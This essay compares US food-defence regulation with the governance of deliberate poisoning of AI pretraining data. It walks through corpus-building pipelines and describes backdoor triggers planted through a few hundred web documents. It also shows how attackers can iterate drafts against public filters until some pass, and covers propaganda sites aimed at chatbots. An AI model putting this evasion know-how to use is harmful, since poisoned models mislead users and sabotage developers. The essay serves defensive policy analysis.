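# Deliberate contamination of AI training data: whether to govern it separately from data quality, as food law does

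## How food law separates sabotage from accidents, and how pretraining data is made

Data poisoning means deliberately placing content in an AI model's training data to change how the model behaves. Large language models learn first from a pretraining corpus, which contains trillions of words and comes largely from the open web. Anyone who can publish a web page or comment on one has some chance of getting text into the corpus. Developers filter this text heavily before training, but mainly to remove spam, repetition and pages a model would learn little from.

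Food producers have a similar pair of problems, since bacteria get into food by accident and occasionally someone poisons it on purpose. United States law treats accidents and sabotage separately, each with its own regulation and written plan.

### Accidents, fraud and sabotage in food law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "food safety" to mean preventing accidental contamination and "food defence" to mean protecting food against deliberate contamination. Its food defence regulation covers only contamination meant to cause wide-scale harm to public health. Economically motivated adulteration, or food fraud, is also deliberate, but done for profit. *Food Defense and Intentional Adulteration from a US/Global Perspective*, a slide presentation by FDA staff, illustrates fraud with the pet food poisonings of March 2007, in which thousands of cats and dogs in North America developed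 acute kidney failure. Investigators found melamine in the wheat gluten used to thicken the food. Someone had presumably added it to make the gluten look more valuable.

The food industry's standard method for preventing accidents is hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. NACMCF, an advisory committee to the US government, laid out its seven principles in *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997). A plant first lists the hazards that are reasonably likely to cause illness or injury if uncontrolled, leaving out any that are less likely. It then identifies the critical control points, the steps where control is possible and essential to keep a hazard at an acceptable level. For each point, it sets a critical limit, which is a measurable maximum or minimum. The remaining principles are to monitor the limits, decide in advance what to do when the process misses one, verify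 that the system works, and keep records.

The committee's worked example is a frozen beef patty. Raw meat may carry *Salmonella* or dangerous strains of *E. coli*. Cooking kills them, and the limit for that step is heat equivalent to 155°F for 16 seconds. One plant might meet the limit by controlling oven temperature, humidity, belt speed and patty thickness, while another might put a thermometer in the meat. Under HACCP, plants rely mainly on controlling the process and use product testing as support, because test results come back slowly and a plant would need a very large number of samples to find low levels of a pathogen reliably.

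HACCP is the model for much of the Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA), which President Obama signed on 4 January 2011. FDA (2016) says the act aims to prevent food safety problems, whereas the agency had primarily reacted to them. In the U.S. Code's *Hazard analysis and risk-based preventive controls*, Congress requires a facility to evaluate hazards that occur naturally or that someone may introduce unintentionally and, as a separate item, hazards that someone may introduce intentionally, "including by acts of terrorism".

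FDA implemented the act through seven main rules, which divide contamination slightly differently than the act does. The preventive controls rule, Part 117 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers both accidents and fraud. The intentional adulteration rule, Part 121, covers acts meant to cause wide-scale harm.

Part 117 expands HACCP. Its current text, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Hazard Analysis, and Risk-Based Preventive Controls* (2015), is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A facility must consider hazards that occur naturally, get in unintentionally, or are added for economic gain. For each, it assesses how severe the illness or injury would be and how likely the hazard is without controls. If a hazard needs a control, the facility chooses among process controls (such as heating), allergen controls, sanitation and supplier checks,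 and prepares a recall plan for the food.

Part 121 came a year later and covers about 3,400 firms with 9,800 facilities, mostly large ones, according to FDA's *FSMA Final Rule for Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration*. Its central term is the actionable process step: a step with a significant vulnerability, at which a countermeasure is both possible and essential. A vulnerability is significant if an attacker who exploited it could reasonably be expected to cause wide-scale harm to public health. The text in eCFR's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016) obliges a facility to:

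- write and carry out a food defence plan, which contains the assessment, the countermeasures and the procedures for managing them;
- conduct a vulnerability assessment of every step in its process, for each type of food, and explain in writing why each step is or is not an actionable process step;
- put a mitigation strategy (the rule's term for a countermeasure) in place at each actionable process step, and explain how it reduces the vulnerability there;
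- monitor the strategies often enough to be sure that staff apply them consistently;
- take corrective action when staff have not applied a strategy properly;
- verify that the monitoring happens, that decisions about corrective action are appropriate, and that the strategies do reduce the vulnerabilities;
- reanalyse the whole plan at least every three years, and all or part of it sooner after a significant change in the process, new information about a vulnerability or a failure of the plan, or when FDA requires it;
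- train the people who work at actionable process steps, and give the assessment and the plan to people with suitable training or experience;
- keep records of all this.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires those records to be kept for at least two years and allows officials to inspect and copy them on request.

The vulnerability assessment has three required elements:

- Impact: how severe and how widespread the harm would be if someone added a contaminant at this step.
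- Access: how easily a person could physically reach the food there, past any lids, seals, doors or railings.
- Ability to succeed: whether an attacker could in fact contaminate the product at this step.

The assessors must also consider an inside attacker, someone with legitimate access who means to do harm. FDA staff cite a case from Japan in late 2013, when a contract worker at a frozen food plant contaminated food with the pesticide malathion. This led to 2,843 reports of illness and a recall of 6.4 million packages. FDA's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2017), a guide for small firms, confirms that each facility may choose its own method for scoring the three elements.

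Parts 117 and 121 both include monitoring, corrective action and verification, and the actionable process steps in Part 121 correspond to the critical control points in Part 117. A facility estimates how probable a hazard is under Part 117, whereas under Part 121 it assumes an attacker and assesses what that person could reach and do. None of the three elements of that assessment is the probability that anyone will try. When a control fails under Part 117, the facility must ordinarily evaluate the affected food and keep it off the market if it cannot vouch for its safety. The corresponding paragraph of Part 121 covers only repairing the countermeasure and making another failure less likely.

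### From web page to trained model

Developers also build a pretraining corpus in a series of steps, and most use roughly the same ones. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on building such corpora, calls the core design of existing pipelines "largely homogeneous", though the order and the thresholds vary. The steps are easiest to follow with an example page, such as a blog post about tomato blight with readers' comments underneath.

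A crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds, first has to download the post. Many site owners turn crawlers away. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such downloads. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open corpus, and all of those in two other widely used corpora. The quality check at this stage concerns addresses more than content. For *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, a blacklist of spam and adult sites removed about 5% of the documents remaining at that point.

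The next step is text extraction. A parser takes the page's code and removes menus, footers and advertising, leaving the post and, usually, the comments. At this stage, developers check whether useful text comes through intact. The AI company Reflection wrote its own parser because the open-source ones often corrupt or drop mathematics and program code, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an unusually detailed account of how one recent model was made.

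Deduplication removes copies. For exact copies, software computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one document per fingerprint. This step alone cut Reflection's collection from 245 billion pages to 97 billion and the CuraWeb team's from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. Fuzzy deduplication removes near-copies, such as the tomato post reprinted on another site with a new headline. The Laguna team, however, removes near-copies only within each snapshot of the web, because it found that pages recurring across snapshots were more likely to contain relevant facts (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026).

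A language filter then estimates the probability that the text is in the target language. The cut-off for English is 0.5 in CuraWeb and 0.65 in the Dolma 3 filters that Graf and colleagues used.

Heuristic filters are fixed rules about the surface of a text. They check the length of the document and of its words, the ratio of symbols to words, and the amount of repetition. They are cheap and rather blunt. Reflection tried a standard set on the technical web pages it had decided to keep, and found that the rules would have deleted 80–88% of the text in mathematics, code and science. It therefore sorted pages by subject first and looked for rules suited to each. To compare candidate rules it had a language model grade a sample of documents from 0 to 4, and then computed for each rule

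efficiency = (average grade of what the rule keeps − average grade of the whole pool) ÷ share of text removed.

A rule that deletes at random scores zero. A good rule raises the average a lot while throwing little away.

Rules like these cannot detect a page that is well formed but empty, so most pipelines add a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document. Reflection trained its classifier on several hundred thousand documents that a larger language model had marked as worth keeping or not. The main test was whether models trained on the classifier's top-ranked text learned more from the same amount of computing. By that measure, it was 1.35 times as efficient as a common open-source classifier. Other teams grade documents on more dimensions. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses a model to score every document for factual accuracy, coherence, information density, grammar, depth,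 web noise and safety.

Reflection's figures give an idea of how much text the process removes. They are in trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and exclude non-English pages, which went through a similar process separately.

| Text remaining after | General English web | All English-language web text, with maths, code and science |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by subject | 100.8 | 111.0 |
| Fuzzy deduplication | 47.0 | 52.7 |
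| Heuristic filters | 14.9 | 19.5 |
| Quality classifiers | 6.7 | 9.7 |

About 7% of the general English text was left at the end, and this after exact deduplication had already removed most of the pages.

A high score lets the tomato post through and may also mean the model sees it several times, because developers repeat the documents they rate best. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example schedule that drops the bottom 40% of the text and shows the model the top 5% seven times. A low score doesn't always exclude a page, since the Laguna developers deliberately keep some middling and poor pages for variety.

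Developers then combine the web pages with material from other sources. For Olmo 3, a model whose developers published all its data, this material included scientific PDFs, code from the hosting site GitHub, and Wikipedia. These sources go through their own checks. For instance, when Reflection finds the same code file in several projects, it prefers the copy from the project with more stars and forks, which indicate popularity among programmers.

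Some of the text also goes through synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rephrases documents or turns them into another format. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes rephrasing scraped Korean web pages to train a Korean model, partly into encyclopedia style and partly into questions and answers. The tomato post could reach a model as a short quiz on plant diseases, with none of its original sentences left.

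In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in the finished corpus from the ones before it. Beam, Reflection's model, was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, including repeats. Many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage that uses a more selective mixture of data. Olmo 3's mixture had 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. For Olmo 3, this meant imitating example answers, learning to prefer better answers to worse ones, and reinforcement learning, where the model tries tasks and receives a reward for doing them well.

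Data quality control here means filtering, deduplication and sampling, which remove bad or useless text whatever its cause. When AI developers speak of "decontamination", they mean removing test questions from training data so that a model cannot score well by having seen the answers, rather than countering sabotage.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Graf and colleagues describe two broad aims that someone poisoning training data may have. The first is to reach the model's future users by getting it to repeat a claim, narrative or recommendation. In their experiments, they planted text that favoured one of two companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and measured whether the trained model favoured the same one. The second aim is to damage the model itself, for example by making it comply with harmful requests.

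Some poisoning changes a model's behaviour generally, for example by making it favour one aircraft maker. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, often a word or phrase. An attacker might publish pages on which an odd phrase is always followed by gibberish, in the hope that a model trained on them will answer with gibberish whenever a user types that phrase. The model behaves normally without the phrase, so a tester who does not know the trigger may see nothing wrong.

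US food regulators decided that preventing accidents and preventing sabotage need separate programmes, even though the two use mostly the same procedures. The question for AI is whether preventing the poisoning of pretraining data also needs a programme separate from data quality control and, if so, what that programme should contain and what legal form it should take.

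## Deciding whether ordinary quality control is enough

A developer that already discards more than nine-tenths of its web text might doubt that it needs a separate programme against poisoning. The need depends mainly on how much poison the existing quality checks would catch. Developers check quality by having people read a random sample of documents and having software score every document.

### What a random sample catches

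Suppose a corpus contains N documents, k of them poisoned, and reviewers draw n documents at random. Each draw misses the poison with probability 1 − k/N, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^n. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is therefore

1 − (1 − k/N)^n

The formula treats the draws as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the corpus.

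Experiments have planted backdoors in models with about 250 poisoned documents. If a corpus of a billion documents contained that many, a sample of 4,000, the minimum under a Chinese standard for manual checks of training data, would almost certainly miss all of them.

| Documents read | Chance of drawing at least one of the 250 |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 2.8 million | 50% |
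| 12 million | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 contaminated documents in a corpus of a billion, reviewers would have to read about 12 million documents chosen at random. At a minute per document, that would occupy 100 people for a year. A billion documents is a small corpus. The CuraWeb team still had 41.4 billion after removing exact copies, and the same search there would take about 500 million readings.

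This assumes that reviewers recognise a poisoned document when they read one. If they recognise only one in ten, they must read ten times as many documents. Finding one poisoned document leaves the other 249 in the corpus, although reviewers then know what to search for.

Sampling works well for ordinary quality problems. If 1% of a corpus is spam, a random sample of 300 documents has a 95% chance of including some. If junk is so rare that a sample of 12 million documents barely catches any, it would hardly affect the model. The case for treating poison differently therefore depends on whether a few hundred documents can change a large model.

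### Filters that read every document

Rarity is less of a problem for software, which can score the whole corpus. A classifier that caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about a million documents, of which one in 4,000 was poisoned. No team could investigate them all, but the developer could delete them, a trivial loss compared with what it already discards.

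A filter that recognised poison would cost little to run, but an attacker can study it first. Suppose it rejects 99% of poisoned pages. An attacker with a copy of the filter can write 300 different drafts, or have a language model write them, and publish whichever ones pass. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A 99% rejection rate measured on pages that weren't designed to pass the filter is therefore a very poor guide to how well it will stop an attacker who tests drafts against it.

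Attackers can often get a copy of the filter. Some widely used classifiers are open source, several developers publish their full recipes, and most pipelines have much the same design. In experiments, planted comments have survived published filters. A secret filter is harder to beat, since the attacker has to guess how it works and cannot easily find out which pages got through.

### How melamine passed the milk test

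Chinese milk suppliers beat a routine quality check in this way in the 2000s, and made about 300,000 children ill.

Dairy companies knew that some suppliers watered down their milk, so they tested its protein. As Scientific American's *Protein Pretense* explains, the standard Kjeldahl test and the Dumas test, another common method, both measure total nitrogen. Chemists then infer the amount of protein from the nitrogen. This inference is sound for ordinary food, because the other main components, carbohydrates and fats, contain no nitrogen. But melamine, a cheap chemical used in plastics, is two-thirds nitrogen by weight. Protein is only about 16% nitrogen, so a gram of melamine registers as roughly four grams of protein.

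Some farmers had already used urea for the same purpose. Li Jie, who ran the laboratory of a dairy company in Heilongjiang province, had long opposed grading milk by its nitrogen. In Economic Observer's *The Path to Poison-Free Milk* (2008), she argues that the test only encouraged cheating. Her company had a dairy farm and tested for a list of possible contaminants instead, though she did not think that was foolproof either: "Somehow, people can always bring forth new ideas in faking."

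A safety reform then added to the incentive. In 2004, 13 babies died after drinking formula made from starch and sugar, and regulators responded with strict nutrition requirements. Protein was expensive, so producers looked for cheaper ways to appear to comply, according to *Emerging food safety risks* (2010), a case study by the International Risk Governance Council. *The Tainted Milk Formula Scandal* (Zhao and Lim, 2008) points out that government price caps squeezed suppliers further. Many dairies bought from independent collection stations that neither the companies nor the state supervised. Zhao and Lim mention two brothers who reportedly could not sell their milk because it had too little protein, and who later learned that melamine would raise its protein reading. Specialist suppliers also appeared, including an illegal workshop in Shandong province that produced 600 tonnes of fake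 protein powder, according to All About Feed's *Death penalty in melamine scandal*.

Sanlu, one of China's largest makers of milk powder, received complaints about sick babies in December 2007. The first child died on 1 May 2008. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), an account by World Health Organization staff, reports that Sanlu found melamine in its products in June but did not tell the local government until August. Fonterra, a New Zealand company that owned 43% of Sanlu, heard about it at a board meeting on 2 August and urged a recall, which local officials blocked. Fonterra then told the New Zealand government, which alerted the Chinese government in September. By December, China had counted 294,000 cases, 51,900 children in hospital and six deaths. A court sentenced two men to death and Sanlu's former chairwoman to life in prison.

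Melamine was so common in infant formula in 2008 that almost any programme of testing for it would have found it. *A Survey on Occurrence of Melamine and Its Analogues* (Wu, Zhao and Li, 2009) reports that inspectors found melamine in 69 of 491 lots made before 14 September 2008. At that rate, 14%, a random sample of 20 lots has a 95% chance of including a contaminated one. Wu and colleagues also analysed Sanlu samples themselves and found melamine in 87 of 111. The pet food poisonings of the year before had already shown that people were using melamine to fake protein. Sanlu was on a government list of trusted brands exempt from inspection, but an inspector who measured only nitrogen would have passed the milk anyway.

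Once laboratories knew what to look for, melamine was easy to find, and all 1,645 later lots of formula tested clean. Peter Leedham, a food-testing executive in China, says in Fox News' *China on alert for leather protein in milk supply* that some producers then switched to protein extracted from leather scraps. This is real cow protein, so inspectors look for traces of leather-curing chemicals. Leedham did not know how common the practice was. Authorities closed one dairy over it in 2009. More than 7,000 spot checks of fresh milk in a later year found no leather protein, although Leedham thought it was more likely to turn up in milk powder.

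Government inspectors found no melamine in the products of Li's company, which had its own farm and sent its own staff to collect milk from others. Controlling who could touch the milk may have kept melamine out, but one local farmer gave the company less credit, saying that people in Heilongjiang had never heard of melamine.

The parallel with training data is fairly close. A quality classifier predicts how another model or a person would grade a page, much as nitrogen predicts protein, and the prediction is reliable mainly for pages that weren't written to score well. But the people who added melamine were committing fraud rather than sabotage. They had little reason to think it would hurt anyone, IRGC notes, because the animal feed industry had used it for years. US law would now put the case under Part 117, the safety rule, rather than Part 121. The case is evidence that a deliberate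 opponent can defeat a routine test, but weaker evidence that sabotage needs its own rule. Sabotage would have been easier in one respect, because a saboteur may need to pass the test only once, while a fraudster has to pass it every day to make money.

### Why likelihood times severity misleads

Many analysts have rated the risk of terrorism by likelihood and severity, much as Part 117 does for food hazards, using the formula

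risk = probability of attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences

or, for short, threat × vulnerability × consequence. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. In their view, estimating probabilities for terrorists is not fundamentally different from estimating them for natural hazards or machines.

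Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can learn what a risk assessment predicts and change their plans. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defenders will have prepared for them, so the attacks that the experts ranked most likely now have no chance of happening. The attacker also avoids the bottom two, because they look too hard, and carries out the third.

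Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may still know more than the defender. In another of their examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B. Both sides believe that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance, and either attack would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The formula favors protecting against B, since a rational attacker would choose it.

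But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- defending lightly against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender does better to spread the money, even though its original estimates were correct.

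Past attacks can mislead as well. Brown and Cox invent a record of successes in which some attackers are much more skilled than others:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers have usually chosen it. A defender who has only that row will strengthen defences against A, and if this drives elite attackers to B, their success rate will nearly double.

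Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, adds that the formula ignores correlations between its three terms and cannot show how best to divide a budget. He suggests that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose a defence with those responses in mind.

Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they lack, and that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula goes wrong in practice. In their example of attacks A and B, the formula gives the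 correct advice if the attacker's research is too weak to change the choice.

The important question is therefore how much an attacker can learn beforehand, and someone poisoning training data can learn a good deal. They can test their poisoned data against public filters and train small models on it to see whether it works. Developers have few known attacks from which to estimate how likely an attack is.

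FDA's vulnerability assessment avoids part of this problem by leaving out the probability of an attack, which defenders are least able to estimate. But an attacker's ability to succeed still depends on what the attacker knows, and a facility that scores its steps one by one may not consider which step an attacker would target once the most vulnerable ones were protected. Leaving out the probability of an attack also makes it harder to decide whether the whole programme is worth its cost.

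### The dispute over a second plan

FDA received more than 200 submissions on its proposed food defence rule, and published its answers with the final rule in 2016. Some commenters argued that food safety and food defence are different disciplines, because safety deals with known risks that a plant can reduce to an acceptable level, while defence deals with changing threats that often nobody can identify. They wanted requirements and terminology that reflected this difference, and some thought HACCP too rigid a model.

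FDA replied that the two are "more similar than they are different". In both, a facility has to work out where the dangers are, choose measures against them, and keep those measures working. But FDA agreed to looser requirements for food defence. If an oven runs too cool, the food may well be unsafe, whereas if someone leaves a tank unlocked, the food is probably fine. A plant can also prove scientifically that a cooking temperature kills bacteria, but it can rarely prove that a lock will prevent tampering. The final rule therefore requires neither scientific validation of countermeasures nor product testing.

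Another commenter thought the rule unnecessary because facilities already had to have food safety plans and a mass poisoning was unlikely. FDA agreed that it was unlikely but said that preventing deliberate contamination requires controls in different places from those in safety plans. It gave the example of a tank of finished syrup. Someone analysing safety hazards would think about contaminated ingredients or inadequate heating, and would probably see no need for a control at the tank, where nothing is likely to go wrong by accident. Someone looking for vulnerabilities would ask whether a person could get to the syrup there and contaminate it successfully, and how many people that would harm. They might then decide that the tank needs a countermeasure.

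One commenter proposed relying on general good manufacturing practice, the baseline rules that every plant follows. FDA considered this too unfocused. Keeping outsiders off the premises, for instance, does nothing to protect the most vulnerable steps from an inside attacker, whom the agency regarded as the greatest threat. Other commenters worried that a written plan, like Brown and Cox's leaked ranking, would help an attacker who obtained it. FDA still required written plans so that it and the facility could check the work, and it encouraged facilities to keep the plans secure.

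Congress had already required facilities to address intentional hazards within a HACCP-type framework, so FDA could not decide the whole question on the merits. The syrup tank example is also based on reasoning, and the agency offered no survey of how many vulnerable steps existing safety plans had missed. Still, the reasoning applies to data. A developer's filtered corpus may sit in cloud storage for weeks before training. Text does not go bad in storage, so quality reviewers have little reason to check it there, but an employee with permission to change the files could add documents after every filter has run.

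### The case for a single programme

There is a reasonable case for leaving deliberate contamination to the teams at AI developers that already manage data quality. Deduplication removes repeated junk, including most copies of a paragraph that an attacker pastes onto a thousand sites. Rules against gibberish and repetition catch crude poison as well as broken web pages. Provenance records, which show where each document came from and what the developer did to it, help trace a bad source whether its owner was careless or hostile.

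Intent is often impossible to establish. A reviewer who finds 500 pages of nonsense may never know whether a faulty template or an attacker produced them, and should delete them in either case. Divided responsibility also causes problems. According to IRGC's account of the melamine case, overlapping responsibilities among Chinese agencies led to poor coordination, which may have prolonged the outbreak.

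These are good reasons to share tools and staff. They are weaker evidence that a quality team pursuing its usual goals would set the tools correctly for both purposes. For example, when the Laguna developers keep near-copies from different snapshots of the web, they also keep the repeated copies of a text that an attacker leaves online for months. Repeating the best-rated text, as in the Olmo 3 schedule, multiplies the effect of any poisoned page that rates highly. Both choices may be right overall, but someone has to consider the attacker before making them.

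The usual measure of success, how much a model learns from the filtered text, would not reveal the mistake either, because letting in 250 more poisoned documents per billion would not noticeably change the result.

The evidence supports a separate assessment of what an attacker could reach and do. It gives much less support to a second set of filters or a second department. Food companies already work in roughly this way, since Part 121 requires a separate vulnerability assessment but lets a facility use records it already keeps for other purposes if they meet certain conditions.

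## Deciding which deliberate acts to cover

A developer that assesses deliberate contamination separately has to decide which deliberate acts to include. FDA faced the same decision, and intent alone could not settle it, because people contaminate food on purpose for very different reasons. In the proposal that became Part 121, FDA (2013) sorted deliberate acts into three kinds:

- acts by disgruntled employees, consumers or competitors who want to damage a company's reputation;
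- economically motivated adulteration, or fraud;
- acts meant to cause massive harm to public health, including terrorism.

The separate rule covers only acts meant to cause massive harm. People who tamper with food out of a grudge or for fraud can also make others ill, but they usually do not intend to.

### Why FDA left out grudges and fraud

Congress had told FDA to protect food at high risk of intentional contamination. FDA rated attacks by disgruntled employees as low risk because, although they happen every year, they generally do little harm. These employees also strike wherever they have access, so stopping them could mean guarding nearly every point in the food system. Someone who wants mass casualties has to choose a point where contamination would reach many people, and there are far fewer of those. Guarding those points also stops any disgruntled employee who tries to attack there.

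Some commenters wanted the rule to cover disgruntled employees anyway, and one pointed out that terrorists could recruit them. FDA replied in 2016 that a recruited employee's motive would have changed, so the rule would cover the attack. But a plant manager could hardly tell in advance which disgruntled employees had been recruited. FDA's own example of an inside attacker, a worker who put malathion in Japanese frozen food, would probably fall outside the rule, because FDA thought the worker was most likely trying to harm the company.

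The proposal's American examples also fit the final rule poorly. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon put *Salmonella* in restaurant food to keep people from voting in a local election, and 751 people fell ill. In 2009, two former employees of a Kansas restaurant put insecticide in its salsa. FDA classed both as attempts to harm public health, but restaurants do not have to register with the agency, so Part 121 does not apply to them.

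FDA left out fraud for a different reason. People who adulterate food for profit want to keep doing it unnoticed, so fraud tends to last a long time and recur in the same ingredients. A company can therefore use past cases to judge whether fraud is reasonably likely, as it does for accidental hazards under Part 117. FDA considered a vulnerability assessment for fraud based on factors such as sudden price changes, complicated supply chains and weak tests, but concluded that nobody could identify all the factors needed to predict a new kind of fraud. That is probably true, but a method based on past cases will also miss new kinds, as it would have missed the first use of melamine.

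### Exemptions by size and activity

Part 121 also exempts some businesses and activities, which are listed in the current eCFR text. The largest group is very small businesses, with average food sales below $10 million a year. FDA's *FSMA Inflation Adjusted Cut Offs* puts the threshold at about $13.7 million in recent prices. FDA did not think such businesses would attract someone who wanted to harm many people. Storage is exempt unless the food is in a liquid storage tank, because an attacker probably could not spread a contaminant evenly through a dry ingredient in a warehouse. Animal food is exempt because contaminating it is unlikely to harm people.

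The rule does not cover dairy farms, even though FDA considered their milk tanks a significant vulnerability. Farmers often leave the tanks unlocked, processors pool the milk from many farms, and children drink it within days. But inspectors and tanker drivers need access to the tanks, and FDA could find no practical way to restrict access that would suit every farm, so it left the problem to a joint federal and state milk programme.

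FDA also refused to exempt additives that make up only 0.01–1% of a food. One commenter had argued that a contaminant would be very dilute by the time anyone ate it, but FDA answered that its own assessments had found cases where contamination at those levels or lower could cause wide-scale harm. Another commenter argued that terrorists would ignore ingredients because they want quick publicity, and a contaminated ingredient might take months to reach anyone. FDA rejected this argument too, because one ingredient can go into many products.

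Those refusals suit training data better than the size exemption does. A revenue threshold would exempt a small non-profit whose corpus dozens of developers use, even though poison in that corpus could reach more models than poison in any single developer's files. A source also shouldn't be exempt because it supplies a tiny share of the corpus, if a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor. A developer has a better claim to an exemption if its model has few users and nobody else builds on its data or model.

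### Lead in the applesauce

In October 2023, health officials in North Carolina linked high blood lead in four young children to pouches of cinnamon applesauce. The seller, WanaBana, recalled nearly three million pouches. *Investigation of Lead and Chromium Exposure After Consumption of Contaminated Cinnamon-Containing Applesauce*, by Troeschel, Buser and colleagues, reports 566 cases across the United States, 542 of them in children under six, and describes this as almost certainly an undercount. The lead came from ground cinnamon that the manufacturer, Austrofood of Ecuador, had bought from a distributor. One sample of the cinnamon was about 0.5% lead by weight.

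The lead was in lead chromate, a pigment that people have illegally added to spices to improve their colour and increase their weight. FDA's *Investigation of Elevated Lead & Chromium Levels* (2023) therefore gives fraud as the agency's "leading hypothesis". Ecuadorian officials named the business that ground the cinnamon as the likely source, but their legal proceedings were still open in February 2024, and Troeschel and colleagues describe the source of the lead chromate as unknown. Fraud is by far the most plausible explanation, but neither the officials nor Troeschel and colleagues established who added the pigment or why.

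FDA applied Part 117, the safety rule. Its warning letter to the manufacturer, *AUSTROFOOD S.A.S* (2024), describes a September 2023 hazard analysis in which Austrofood listed lead in cinnamon as a potential hazard. The company had decided that the hazard needed no control because the supplier had no "historical precedents". FDA replied that lead is common in spices and especially dangerous to young children, so the company should have required a control whether or not anyone was cheating. Earlier cases of people adding lead to spices also made fraud foreseeable.

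Austrofood's plan called for a yearly visit to the distributor, but the company had checked only paperwork. According to The Examination's *Lead-tainted applesauce pouches sailed through gaps in US food safety system*, Austrofood never tested the cinnamon or the applesauce, and relied on a certificate that the cinnamon was virtually free of lead. FDA's *WanaBana USA LLC* (2024) points out that the American importer's checks on Austrofood also gave no assurance that anyone was controlling the hazards.

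So a rule already covered the contamination, but the companies did not follow it. The uncertain motive did not matter, because a laboratory test detects lead equally well whether it came from soil, a fraudster or a poisoner.

The division between the rules would matter more if someone had poisoned the cinnamon at the grinder with a substance never before found in a spice. Part 117 would have given Austrofood little reason to test for it. Part 121 would have required the company to consider who could tamper with the cinnamon in its own plant, but it doesn't require product testing or supplier checks. The rules therefore cover sabotage by a supplier less thoroughly than fraud by a supplier.

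Neither rule applied directly to the grinder. Under eCFR's *Who does not have to register under this subpart?*, a foreign plant need not register if another plant processes its food further, and Part 121 covers only plants that must register. FDA could put the distributor on import alerts and send warning letters to the manufacturer and importers. FDA's *Post-Incident Response Activities* dates the import alerts to June 2024. An AI developer that downloads a ready-made corpus is in much the same position as Austrofood. A duty that covered only what happens on the developer's own computers would miss anything someone added before the download.

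### Deliberate acts that reach training data

The three kinds of act in the FDA's proposal have rough equivalents in AI. Sabotage is meant to cause harm through the trained model, fraud is meant to make money, and vandalism is aimed at the developer, as when an employee acts on a grudge.

| Act | Closest equivalent | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor | Sabotage | Separate assessment |
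| State propaganda aimed at models | Sabotage, if political harm counts | Quality control for known sites and copies; separate assessment for disguised material |
| Search-engine and product manipulation | Fraud | Quality control |
| Activists' corrupting text | Vandalism, sometimes with the effects of sabotage | Quality control for gibberish; separate assessment for plausible errors |
| Artists' protective tools | Vandalism at most | Quality control and licensing |
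| Vendors' cheap or machine-made data | Fraud | Supplier checks within quality control |

Backdoors are the clearest case for a separate assessment, because ordinary tests can miss them. Propaganda is harder to place.

The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites attract few readers and are awkward to use, so the group suspected that they were intended for AI models rather than people, a practice it called "LLM grooming". The group inferred this motive, and the network may only be trying to flood search engines and social media.

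In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate for four chatbots, which repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. The references appeared mostly on subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered, and the researchers concluded that a shortage of good sources explained them better than successful manipulation did.

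The wording of the questions probably explains some of the difference. Later that year, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, tested four chatbots. The chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in just over a tenth of answers to neutral questions, and in about a quarter of answers to questions worded to elicit a pro-Russian reply.

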